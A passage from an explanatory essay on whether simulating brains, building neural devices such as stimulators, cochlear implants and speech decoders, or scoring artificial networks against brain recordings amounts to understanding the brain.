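Defenders of the necessity claim can reply that astronomers do build stars, by programming the equations for gravity, pressure and fusion into a computer and watching the simulated star age. It seems fair to ask for a simulation from someone who claims to understand a process, because a program won't run if its author has left out a step. But it will run with a wrong step, or with a number its author picked to make the result come out right.

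*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) therefore distinguishes simulation from emulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. As the report uses the terms, a simulation only has to match the original's outputs, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up.

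Only an emulation is relevant to the necessity claim, because a program that merely matches outputs may work differently from the original. Choosing the level of detail is difficult. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and their candidates include hormones and the non-neuronal cells called glia. One reasonable test is to damage the original and the copy in the same way. If someone cuts the same carry wire in the engineer's calculator and in a good emulation of it, both should make the same mistakes.

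### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a hard case because a lack of materials can't explain the failure to simulate it faithfully. It is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, and an ordinary computer is powerful enough to simulate it. In 1986, after 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, or connectome. The diagram showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, about 600 direct electrical connections and about 2,000 connections to muscles. Forty years later, nobody has produced a faithful simulation.

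One reason is that the diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, or whether one neuron excites or inhibits the next. For example, if neurons A and B both connect to C and both excite it, C responds to either, but if B inhibits it, C responds to A only while B is quiet. If we don't know whether each of ten connections excites or inhibits, the same diagram fits 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different circuits, even ignoring their strengths. The 1986 diagram also combined data from several worms, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

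The worm's neurons also communicate outside this wiring. Its genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on distant neurons over seconds to hours. Biologists have so far identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time with light and measured how the signals spread, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that no one would have expected from the wiring diagram.

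Finally, modellers need to know how each neuron's activity changes over time. Most of the worm's neurons seem to respond by degrees instead of firing all-or-nothing pulses, but researchers have made the electrical recordings needed to determine this for only a few of them. Imaging covers more neurons but is slow. One large data set from 2023 contains recordings of about 150 neurons in the head, measured 1.7 times a second for 16 minutes per worm.

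Modellers have filled these gaps with guesses and fitting. OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, produced basic crawling, but its contributors had to infer many electrical properties from other species. BAAIWorm, from 2024, models 136 of the neurons in detail and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles, so that what the worm senses affects how it moves. It can zigzag towards a chemical as real worms do. But its makers checked only five neurons against electrical recordings, and they used an optimisation procedure to choose synapse properties that reproduced the recorded activity. Other properties might have reproduced it equally well. Neither project included neuropeptides.

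The failure to build the worm does reveal a lack of understanding, because what is missing is knowledge rather than materials. Much of that missing knowledge is measurements, which is a more modest problem than a missing theory. The failure also shows only that biologists don't understand the whole worm. By switching neurons on and off with light, they have identified some that control its crawling rhythm, and they can explain that much without being able to build the rest.

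### Flies on a computer

Work on the fruit fly has gone better in some ways, although its brain has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model with over 127,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Each model neuron has a voltage that drifts back to a resting value. When an upstream neuron fires, it pushes the voltage up or down in proportion to the number of synapses between the two, and every synapse has the same strength. The direction depends on the upstream neuron's chemical transmitter, which other researchers had predicted. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

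W was the only number the modellers had to fit. They set it so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 pulses a second made a motor neuron for the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. They then checked 164 of the model's predictions against experiments on real flies, including some in which they silenced or activated particular neurons, and 91 percent were correct.

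Because there was so little room for fitting, this is good evidence that wiring explains a lot about these circuits. But the tests mostly concerned two well-studied behaviours, feeding and grooming. The model leaves out electrical connections and most slower chemical effects, and its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, call the results encouraging but note that nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain with its normal background activity.

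Another team, led by Janne Lappalainen, started from the wiring of the fly's visual system and used training to find the missing connection strengths. They trained a model of about 45,000 neurons to detect motion in film clips, and its neurons came to respond most strongly to the same directions of movement as their counterparts in real flies. This match depended on the model having the correct wiring and on each synapse being correctly set to excite or inhibit.

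In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems went much further and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company said it had connected an emulation of over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses to a virtual body, and that the body then showed several behaviours. The company's video got millions of views.

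Neuroscientists were less impressed. The blog post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that Eon combined existing models of the brain and body, and that the video came out without data or a write-up. It also asks how the brain model could control the body without a model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, as conceding that the company could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon who takes uploading seriously, said he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies, a foundation that works on brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed criteria for success.

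Two weeks after the announcement, Bingni Brunton and colleagues posted a preprint that shows why such criteria matter. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how a neural network based on the worm's connectome could drive a virtual fly's body. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring can hardly explain the walking. If deep learning can make even a worm's connectome drive a fly's body, a video of a walking fly is very weak evidence that the brain model is right. Shiu's experiments with silenced neurons are a much better test.

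### Would a perfect copy explain anything?

The most expensive attempt to simulate a brain was the European Union's Human Brain Project, which started in 2013 and cost about €600 million. It was based on a plan by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who said in 2009 that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's management and narrow aims, and many thought that a detailed simulation was premature. The project changed its leadership and turned largely to shared brain atlases and computing tools. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

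The critics had a point about the data. Researchers have since run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and without a human wiring diagram to copy. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully checked the reconstructions of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

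The project never got far enough to show whether a perfect copy would have helped. As Padamsey told Cashin-Garbutt, an atom-by-atom simulation would have too many parameters for anyone to understand. Its makers would have Dretske's blueprint, but it would be too long to read. A perfect copy of a fly would, in one sense, just give laboratories another fly to study.

A copy on a computer would still be much easier to study than a living fly. Researchers could record every neuron at once, repeat the same second of its life a thousand times, and remove one connection at a time to see what changed. Zanichelli and colleagues expect insight from this kind of control, and modellers already get a little of it from imperfect copies. Shiu and colleagues activated neurons in their model and found that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e should inhibit feeding, then confirmed this in real flies. A person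 can understand this explanation of what those neurons do without simulating the other 127,000.

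## Brain devices and treatments that worked before they were explained

Doctors have often controlled the nervous system with treatments that no one could yet explain, sometimes for more than a century, much as the shopkeeper gets totals from his calculator without knowing how it adds. But the doctors usually knew more than the shopkeeper does, including some theory.

### Ether and olive oil

In October 1846, at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, the dentist William Morton had a patient breathe ether vapour, and a surgeon then cut a tumour from the man's neck. Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia, had operated with ether in 1842 but had not yet published his results. Doctors knew that someone who breathed enough ether would stop responding to pain and recover after breathing air again, but they did not know what ether did to the brain.

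Physics helped anaesthetists before brain science did. The London doctor John Snow, later known for his work on cholera, realised that warm air takes up much more ether than cold air, so the same sponge could give very different doses in different rooms. In 1847 he described an inhaler with a water bath to control the temperature, and a set of signs for judging how deeply a patient was anaesthetised.

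Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it one needs. In modern terms, let MAC be the pressure of the gas in the lungs, in atmospheres, at which half of patients do not move when the surgeon cuts. Let λ be how many times more concentrated the gas becomes in oil than in the air above it. The rule is then

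MAC × λ ≈ constant

For halothane the product is about 0.0075 × 224 = 1.7, and for nitrous oxide it is about 1.04 × 1.4 = 1.5. The doses differ by a factor of almost 140, but the products differ by only about 15%.

Because cell membranes consist largely of fatty molecules called lipids, most researchers for much of the twentieth century thought that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the membranes of neurons and disturbing them. The oil rule predicts doses well, but that doesn't make this explanation correct, and the rule has exceptions. Alcohols with longer carbon chains dissolve better in oil and are stronger anaesthetics, but they stop working at about 13 carbons. The drug etomidate comes in two mirror-image forms that dissolve equally well in oil, yet one is more than ten times as potent as the other. Warming a membrane by about one degree disturbs it roughly as much as a surgical dose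 of anaesthetic does, but a slight fever doesn't cause unconsciousness.

In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that the oil rule could hold for a protein too. Many different anaesthetics blocked luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, at concentrations close to those that anaesthetise animals, and the preparation contained no lipid. An oily pocket of limited size in a protein would explain both the rule and why the longest alcohols don't anaesthetise. But luciferase has nothing to do with anaesthesia, so the experiment showed only that proteins were possible targets.

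Better evidence came from changing a suspected target. In 2003, Rachel Jurd and colleagues reported on mice with a single amino acid changed in the GABA-A receptor, a protein that makes neurons less likely to fire. Etomidate and propofol no longer stopped these mice from pulling away from a painful pinch, but halothane still did at only slightly higher doses. So propofol must produce this effect through that receptor, and halothane must have other targets. Ketamine mainly blocks a different receptor, one that excites neurons.

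Researchers still disagree about how such changes in single proteins make a whole person unconscious. Some emphasise circuits that also control sleep, while others emphasise a breakdown of communication between areas of the cortex. Researchers have not entirely abandoned explanations involving lipids either. In 2020 Mahmud Arif Pavel and colleagues reported that chloroform and isoflurane break up clusters of lipids in the membrane, which indirectly opens a protein channel that reduces the neuron's activity.

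### Stimulating the brain against Parkinson's disease

In 1987 the neurosurgeon Alim-Louis Benabid was operating in Grenoble on patients with severe tremor. The standard treatment was to use an electrode to destroy a small part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Surgeons first passed a current through the electrode to check its position. Benabid noticed that the tremor stopped at about 100 pulses a second and returned when he switched off the current. He began to implant stimulators instead of destroying tissue.

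Theory played a larger part in the next step, treating the slowness and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. The disease kills neurons that supply the chemical dopamine, and by 1990 neurologists had a model of how this impairs movement. In this model, the loss of dopamine makes a small structure called the subthalamic nucleus overactive. It then overexcites an output nucleus that inhibits the thalamus, so the thalamus excites the motor cortex too little. Hagai Bergman and colleagues tested this by destroying the subthalamic nucleus in monkeys with a drug-induced form of the disease, and the monkeys moved better. Benabid's group began stimulating the same nucleus in patients in 1993.

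The model gave surgeons a good target, but it is at best incomplete. It predicts that destroying part of the output nucleus will worsen the involuntary movements that many patients get from their medication, when in practice the surgery reduces them.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why stimulation helps. Many first assumed that it silences neurons in the nucleus, because it has much the same effect as destroying the nucleus. Recordings near the electrode often show neurons firing less, but the current also excites the fibres that carry signals out of the nucleus. Takao Hashimoto and colleagues found in 2003 that stimulating the nucleus in monkeys made neurons downstream fire more. Others therefore think that the regular pulses override an abnormal pattern of firing. In untreated patients, many neurons in the nucleus fire together 13 to 30 times a second, and this rhythm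 weakens during stimulation, usually as movement improves.

In 2009, Viviana Gradinaru and colleagues distinguished between some of these possibilities by using light to control chosen neurons in rodents. Silencing neurons in the subthalamic nucleus did not relieve the symptoms, but rapidly stimulating the fibres entering it did. This counts against the idea that silencing the nucleus is enough, although light and electric current affect tissue differently, and a rodent is only a rough model of a patient. There may also be more than one mechanism, since tremor often stops within seconds while walking problems can take hours or days to improve.

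Engineers can use the rhythm without knowing whether it causes the symptoms, as long as it is a reliable sign of them. In 2025 American regulators approved a stimulator that automatically adjusts its current to rhythms it records in the patient's brain.

### Hearing through a few electrodes

In a healthy inner ear, or cochlea, about 3,500 inner hair cells turn vibrations into nerve signals. A cochlear implant bypasses them and stimulates the auditory nerve directly, usually through 12 to 22 electrodes.

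Cochlear implant designers knew which electrode should carry which frequencies, because Georg von Békésy had shown that high notes make the cochlea vibrate most near its entrance and low notes most near its far end. They knew much less about how the brain would interpret the signals. In 1957 André Djourno and Charles Eyriès stimulated the auditory nerve of a deaf man in Paris, who heard rhythms and learned to recognise a few words but could not follow speech. Many hearing researchers doubted that any implant could do much better with so few channels.

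A modern cochlear implant splits sound into frequency bands and measures how loud each band is from moment to moment, discarding most of the fine detail within the band. It then sends pulses of matching strength to the electrode for that band. In 1991 Blake Wilson and colleagues showed that users understood speech much better when the implant sent pulses to one electrode at a time, because currents from neighbouring electrodes otherwise interfere.

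Robert Shannon and colleagues helped explain in 1995 why this is enough. They removed the same kind of detail from recorded speech, keeping only the changing loudness of a few frequency bands and filling each band with noise. After some practice, people with normal hearing understood almost everything in quiet surroundings with as few as three bands, evidently because speech is very redundant. The result explains what a listener needs from the signal, but not how the brain recognises words in it.

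The brain also has to adapt. Chirimuuta notes that the implant provides far fewer frequency channels than a natural ear, and that the auditory cortex has to learn to recover speech from them. For children born deaf, implants work best before the age of two, when the brain is most adaptable. Researchers still dispute how this adaptation works. In deaf people, parts of the auditory cortex can start responding to sight, and researchers disagree about whether this interferes with an implant or helps its user combine sound with lip-reading. Most users still have difficulty with background noise and music.

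### Turning brain activity into movement

A brain-computer interface records brain activity, and its decoder translates that activity into a command, for example to move a cursor or a robotic arm. Jose Carmena and colleagues built a fairly simple decoder for two monkeys in 2003.

While a monkey used a pole to move a cursor, electrodes recorded neurons in several areas of its cortex, and a computer counted how often each neuron fired in short intervals. If these counts are r₁ to rₙ, a linear decoder estimates the velocity v of the hand as

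v̂ = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ + c

The researchers choose the weights w and the constant c that minimize the squared error (v − v̂)² over the whole recording. The same method can estimate hand position or grip force. Carmena's team then disconnected the pole and let the decoder move the cursor. The monkeys did worse at first but improved with practice, and they soon stopped moving their arms.

Suppose neuron A fires 20 times a second when the hand is still, and two more times a second for every centimetre per second that the hand moves to the right, while neuron B fires two fewer. A decoder can then calculate the hand's velocity as (A − B)/4, where A and B are the firing rates. At five centimetres a second, A fires 30 times a second and B fires 10 times, so the decoder gives 20/4 = 5. Physiologists have argued for decades about what motor cortex neurons represent, but a decoder works as long as the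 relation between firing and movement holds. The neurons could control the direction of the hand, control a muscle that happens to pull harder in that direction, or merely receive a copy of the command.

The user's brain can also correct for a poor decoder. If the cursor keeps going to the left of where a monkey aims, the monkey sees the error and learns to aim further right. Andrew Schwartz, whose laboratory trained monkeys to feed themselves marshmallows with a robotic arm, said his own decoder was "not exactly what is going on in the brain". According to Schwartz, whom Chirimuuta quotes, the monkey's brain adapts its signals to suit the algorithm, so the exact position of the electrodes is not crucial. In 2009, Karunesh Ganguly and Carmena shuffled a decoder's weights among the neurons so that it no longer predicted the monkeys' arm movements, and the monkeys still learned to use it.

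Even so, these decoders built on earlier physiology. Physiologists had known since the nineteenth century roughly which part of the cortex controls movement. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues found that many neurons there fire most when the arm moves in one preferred direction, and progressively less as the movement turns away from it. This gave engineers reason to expect that a weighted sum would work.

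The same approach now lets paralysed people type. The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type* describes an interface in which users attempt to extend, press down or curl one of their ten fingers, which gives 30 combinations for letters and punctuation. A participant with a spinal cord injury reached 110 characters a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. Another participant, who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles, reached 47 characters a minute.

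### Decoding speech

Someone who can't speak intelligibly may still have working speech areas in the cortex. Matthew Willsey, a neurosurgeon who implants brain devices, explains in News India Times' *She lost her voice* that the brain still tries to produce a "p" even if the command doesn't reach the mouth properly.

The best results so far come from a man with ALS. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe how his decoder works:

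1. Four small arrays in the speech area of his motor cortex, with 64 electrodes each, measure voltages 30,000 times a second. For each electrode, a computer counts the sharp dips that mark the firing of nearby neurons and measures the power of the signal. This gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a trained network uses these numbers to estimate the probability of each of 39 English speech sounds, of silence, and of a "blank" that adds nothing to the text.
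3. Software merges repeated sounds and drops the blanks, so that K, K, blank, A, T, T becomes K, A, T. The researchers can therefore train the network on whole sentences without marking when he attempted each sound.
4. Language models, which estimate how likely different sequences of words are, help find the most probable sentence from a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

The last step can correct many mistakes by using knowledge of English. Suppose the network gives "bat" a probability of 60% and "pat" 40%, and the next words are "the dog". If a language model rates "pat the dog" as 20 times as likely as "bat the dog", the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "bat" and 0.4 × 20 = 8 for "pat". The system chooses "pat", with a probability of 8/8.6, or about 93%.

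Khanday (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, tried to decode speech without a separate language model. The decoder got 23.8% of characters wrong on recordings from a participant with ALS, mainly because it misplaced the breaks between words. Character error rates aren't directly comparable with word error rates, but the result suggests that the brain signals carry a lot of information and that accurate decoding still depends heavily on the language model.

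The table shows how accuracy has changed. Most of the figures come from the review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026). One comes from *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, and the 0.8% comes from Card and colleagues.

| Year | Participant | Vocabulary | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | One, after a brain-stem stroke | 50 | 25.6% |
| 2023 | One, with severe paralysis | 1,024 | 25% |
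| 2023 | One, with ALS | 125,000 | 23.8% |
| 2024 | One, with ALS | 125,000 | 2.5% |
| 2026 | The same man as in 2024 | 125,000 | 0.8% |
| 2026 | One, locked in and on a ventilator | 50 | 22% |

The 0.8% error rate applies to sentences the man read from a screen while trying to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute. When he only mouthed the words, he reached about 50 words a minute with a 3.5% error rate. At home he used the system for over 3,800 hours and averaged 56 words a minute, compared with about 6 when he typed with a head-controlled mouse. He rated 53% of his 183,060 sentences as correct straight away, corrected another 13%, and called 26% mostly correct. The device is remarkable for him, but conversation is harder than reading prompts. Natural conversation also runs at about 160 words a minute, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces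 for Motor Impairment*.

The result also comes from only one man. The locked-in participant had been unable to speak for a long time, and with an unrestricted vocabulary the decoder still got 48% of words wrong in the best session block. GeekWeek's *Pierwszy taki implant mózgowy na świecie. AI czyta chorym w myślach* reports a similar contrast in a Californian study that decoded set phrases and gestures together. One participant's median accuracy was 100% in three of five tests, while the other's accuracy averaged 75% for speech.

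Some of the main advances of 2025 were in speed and in the kinds of speech researchers could decode. Kaylo Littlejohn and colleagues built a system that started to speak about a second after it detected an attempt to speak. It reached 47.5 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, but *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) notes that each test sentence had appeared in training about seven times on average. Erin Kunz and colleagues worked with four participants and decoded sentences that people only imagined saying. At best, they decoded 74% of words correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000.

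The newest claims need more testing. A Shanghai team used a second implant to detect tones and decoded a woman's attempted Mandarin at about 80 characters a minute, with over 95% accuracy and no fixed vocabulary. The team has not published a paper, according to Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026). The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes a system that turns brain signals directly into a voice within about 10 milliseconds. Listeners could understand 94% of the words after the researchers reanalysed their data, but outside experts still want to see this in real time. Neuralink demonstrated phone calls through its implant but gave no accuracy figures, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Управління iPhone силою думки*.

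Relying on correlations can also cause errors. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don't put words in my mouth*, report that hearing speech can falsely activate a speech interface. A decoder trained on brain activity from attempted speech may not distinguish it from similar activity with another cause.

### What can an implant reveal about the brain?

Neuroscientists hoped early on to use interfaces to explain the brain as well as to help patients. Miguel Nicolelis, a co-author of Carmena's study, wrote in 2003 that interfaces could become "the core of a new experimental approach". Two philosophers were more sceptical, for different reasons.

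*Simulation experiments in bionics* (Datteri, 2009) discusses an experiment on lampreys, eel-like fish that right themselves when the water rolls them over. Pavel Zelenin and colleagues wanted to know how certain neurons in the brainstem control this movement. They fixed a lamprey to a motorised platform and bypassed the pathway from these neurons to the body. A computer read the neurons' activity and tilted the platform using a rule that the researchers suspected the pathway followed. When they tipped the platform, the lamprey righted itself, so they concluded that the rule was correct.

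According to Datteri, this reasoning requires that the interface does not disturb the system in uncontrolled ways, the artificial part follows the suspected rule, and nothing else in the animal has changed. If the lamprey's brain had learned to compensate for a wrong rule, the animal would have stayed upright anyway. The brains of monkeys and people do change as they learn to use an implant, so he doubted that experiments on them could tell us much about the normal brain unless researchers could rule out such changes.

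Carl Craver's 2010 objection would apply even to a brain that never changed. He distinguishes three ways a prosthesis can succeed. It has affordance validity if it can take over the original part's role in the larger system, phenomenal validity if it turns inputs into outputs as the original does, and mechanistic validity if its parts, their activities and their organisation resemble the original's. A cochlear implant has a good deal of affordance validity, because people can follow speech with it. But its pulses differ from the signals of a healthy ear, and it contains nothing like a hair cell.

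Success of the first kind doesn't establish either of the others, because of multiple realizability. Craver concludes that engineers gain maker's knowledge, which here means knowing how to make the brain work for us, while basic neuroscientists try to explain how it works on its own. He calls the difference "a blessing for engineers, and a mild epistemic curse for basic researchers".

Chirimuuta answers Datteri by pointing out that ordinary experiments change the brain too. In vision experiments, for example, volunteers practise judging artificial patterns until they stop improving. This alters neurons in the visual cortex, and researchers usually start recording only afterwards. If such changes made an experiment worthless, neuroscientists would have to discard much of what they know about perception and movement.

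This shows that the ban on changes can't be a general rule, but it still applies to the lamprey experiment. Zelenin's team bypassed a pathway and drew a conclusion about it from the fact that the whole animal stayed upright, so they needed the rest of the animal to be unchanged. In a vision experiment, researchers study the neurons that practice has altered. Carmena's team likewise studied the neurons connected to the decoder and could follow the changes as they happened. Datteri's condition is reasonable if he limits it to experiments like the one on lampreys.

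The comparison with ordinary experiments does not answer Craver, since he can accept that all experiments change the brain and still deny that a working prosthesis explains it. Chirimuuta answers him that neuroscientists also look for principles that hold across many different circuits. She proposes a fourth kind of success, organisational validity. A model has it if it captures such principles, for example how groups of neurons encode a movement, even if it gets the individual neurons wrong. If a principle still holds after the circuit changes, the change is useful evidence that the principle is general.

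Her main example is Carmena's monkeys. One view was that neurons in the motor cortex respond to the arm's movement, and another was that they represent a more abstract goal. When the decoder began controlling the cursor, the neurons became less sensitive to the cursor's direction, even while the monkeys still moved their arms. As the monkeys got better at steering the cursor by sight, the sensitivity partly returned. The researchers concluded that both views were partly right. They could test this only because the interface separated arm movement from cursor movement.

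This is a good answer to the claim that interfaces cannot help to explain the brain. Craver is still right that a prosthesis's success alone is weak evidence, because Carmena's evidence came from recording the neurons while the monkeys learned. Chirimuuta also has to assume that an implant does not radically change how the brain works. She argues that the changes that do occur resemble those in ordinary motor learning, which is plausible for a monkey that practises with a cursor but less certain for someone whose brain has reorganised after an injury.

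Some of her other examples are weaker. Nicolelis and Mikhail Lebedev argued that the brain spreads information over large groups of neurons, partly because their decoders needed around 50 neurons to control a robotic arm accurately. Other laboratories have needed fewer. The number also depends on how noisy the recordings are and how good the decoder is, so it doesn't directly measure how many neurons the brain uses to move a real arm.

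In a newer example, the man with ALS can control a computer cursor by imagining hand movements, even though his electrodes are in the speech area. Card and colleagues report that he does so about as well as people with implants in the hand area. This shows that the speech area can provide signals for a cursor. To find out whether it normally helps control the hand, researchers would need to record from it in people who can still move their hands.

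## Do networks that predict brains and behaviour explain them?

The decoders that turn brain activity into speech or movement use recordings to predict what a person is trying to do. Neuroscientists also work in the opposite direction, giving an artificial network the same picture that a monkey or a person is looking at and using the activity inside the network to predict the activity in the brain. Some trained networks are very good at this, but that does not by itself show that they work the way the brain does.

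### Scoring a network against a brain

Suppose researchers record one neuron in a monkey's visual cortex while the monkey looks at 1,000 pictures. They run the same pictures through a network and record the activity of each unit in one layer. They then predict the neuron's firing rate r from a weighted sum of these activities, using the same kind of formula as the decoder for Carmena's monkeys.

If the layer has more units than there are pictures, some set of weights will usually reproduce all 1,000 responses exactly, even if the network has nothing in common with the brain. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which penalises large weights by minimising Σ(r − r̂)² + αΣw², where r̂ is the predicted rate and w are the weights. They then score the predictions on new pictures.

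The score is usually the correlation between the predicted and actual responses, corrected for noise. A neuron's responses to the same stimulus vary, so even a perfect model would make some errors. If two sets of recordings of the same neuron correlate at 0.64, a perfect model could reach a correlation of only √0.64 = 0.8 with either set. A network that reaches 0.56 gets a corrected score of 0.56/0.8 = 0.7, so it accounts for 0.7², or about half, of the variation that a perfect model could explain. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) uses this method for both human brain scans and macaque recordings.

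### Better at photographs, worse at brains

The method became popular because of a surprising result that Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported in 2013 and 2014. They trained networks only to recognise objects, yet the networks' units predicted the responses of neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, better than a network trained directly on those neurons. This suggested that recognising objects is a large part of that area's function, although networks later trained without labelled objects also predicted the neurons well.

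In The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher calls the similarity astonishing, since nothing in the training required it. In 2018 researchers set up Brain-Score, a website that ranks networks by how well they match brains and behaviour. In 2021 Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues used the same method for language. GPT-2, an early language model trained to predict the next word, did especially well, and the researchers concluded that the brain's language areas may also be predicting words.

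For some years, networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting neurons' responses. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, show that this is no longer true. Networks improved at both until they correctly labelled about 70% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, and explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks have since predicted the responses less well. They tested hundreds of networks, of which 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of these four, released in 2023, predicted the responses only about as well as a network from 2019.

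To find out why, the researchers asked people to mark the parts of a photograph that helped them recognise the object, and compared these with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The most accurate networks relied more on things people ignore, such as backgrounds and watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the parts people had marked, the networks also predicted the neurons better.

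This is a problem for Cao and Yamins's argument that hard tasks have few possible solutions, because the networks became less like the brain as they got better at the task. Cao and Yamins could reply that monkeys did not evolve to label photographs from the internet, which can contain cues, such as watermarks, that natural scenes lack.

### What a high score shows

A high score shows that a weighted sum of the network's activity contains much of the information in the neuron's response. Researchers can use this sum to predict how the neuron will respond to similar pictures, but they can't conclude from the score that the network and the brain do the same thing with the information.

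Suppose a network has two inner units, which hold the numbers a and b, and an output unit that adds them. A second network holds the same two numbers but subtracts them. The inner units of each network perfectly predict those of the other, although the networks compute different things. A third network also adds, but its single inner unit holds only the total. That unit can't predict the two units in the first network, because a total of 85 could come from 47 and 38 or from 50 and 35. How well one network's units predict another's therefore doesn't reliably show whether the two networks do the same thing. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reports the same problem in simple trained networks, where the prediction scores depended mainly on whether a network had kept information that its task didn't need.

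Networks built in very different ways can also match brain activity equally well. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people who had watched over 1,000 short video clips. Developers had trained one of the top-scoring networks to fill in missing parts of videos, another to match pictures with captions, and a third to work out three-dimensional shape. The top networks also differed in layout and training data, but many of their scores were too close to tell apart.

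Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, suggest that a good score should mean that a network resembles a brain as closely as another brain does. On a widely used set of monkey recordings, networks already reach about 90% of this standard, so another monkey's brain may also fail to explain much of the variation they miss. In parts of the frontal cortex, networks are still far below the standard.

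When Höfling and colleagues applied this standard to their linear predictions, the best networks passed in almost every visual area. But the standard is lenient for brain scans, because one person's scan is a noisy predictor of another's, while a network's activity has no scanner noise. They therefore added a stricter test. Each visual area resembles some areas more than others, and this pattern is much the same from person to person. A network layer that models an area well should have the same pattern of resemblances. None of the networks matched the pattern as well as another person's brain did, and the family of video networks with the highest ordinary scores did poorly for most areas.

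Another check is to count how many of the network's units it takes to predict a neuron. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) points out that a network with a single unit that behaves just like the neuron would get the same score as one that needs a weighted sum of all its units to make the same prediction.

Even a single network's behaviour could be produced by many different mechanisms. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, start with a trained network and look for changes to its weights that hardly affect its outputs. They make a small change of this kind, correct any error it causes, and repeat. Image classifiers altered this way eventually differed more from the originals in their internal activity than separately trained networks with other architectures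 did.

They also tried this on a small network that had learned to remember three bits. The original network stored each of the eight possible memories as a fixed pattern of activity. In one altered version, the activity kept drifting within eight separate regions instead of settling. Both versions gave the right answers. Some altered networks did worse when the researchers disturbed their activity or made them hold a memory for longer, so tests like these can reveal differences that don't show up in ordinary performance.

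Choosing test items carefully also helps. Fedorenko and Eghbal Hosseini looked for sentences that different language models represented differently. None of the models matched people's brains on these sentences, though they did on sentences where the models agreed. An average score over ordinary sentences would have hidden this difference.

### Networks trained on brain recordings

All these networks learned to do a task, and researchers compared them with brains afterwards. Other researchers train networks directly on recordings of brain activity. In 2025 a group that included Andreas Tolias published a network trained on the activity of large numbers of neurons in the mouse visual cortex. It can predict responses to new kinds of stimuli and in new mice. Serre and Pavlick (2025) write in *From Prediction to Understanding* that the network also captures information about the neurons' types,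 shapes and connections, but that this does not reveal how the circuits compute.

A newer model, TRIBE v2, predicts human brain scans from what people see, hear and read. The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* reports that an earlier version beat 263 teams in a 2025 prediction contest and that accuracy is still rising as the developers add data. The model treats the brain as a passive observer and so leaves out decision-making, which is a serious omission because the brain spends much of its time deciding what to do.

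The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* suggests that training across many animals is possible because their neurons take part in similar collective patterns of activity. But it warns that the resulting model could be like the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which was as large as the empire it showed and therefore useless.

Such a model, like a perfect simulation of a brain, would still be easier to experiment on than the brain itself. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025) suggests testing ideas on the model and then checking the findings on real brains.

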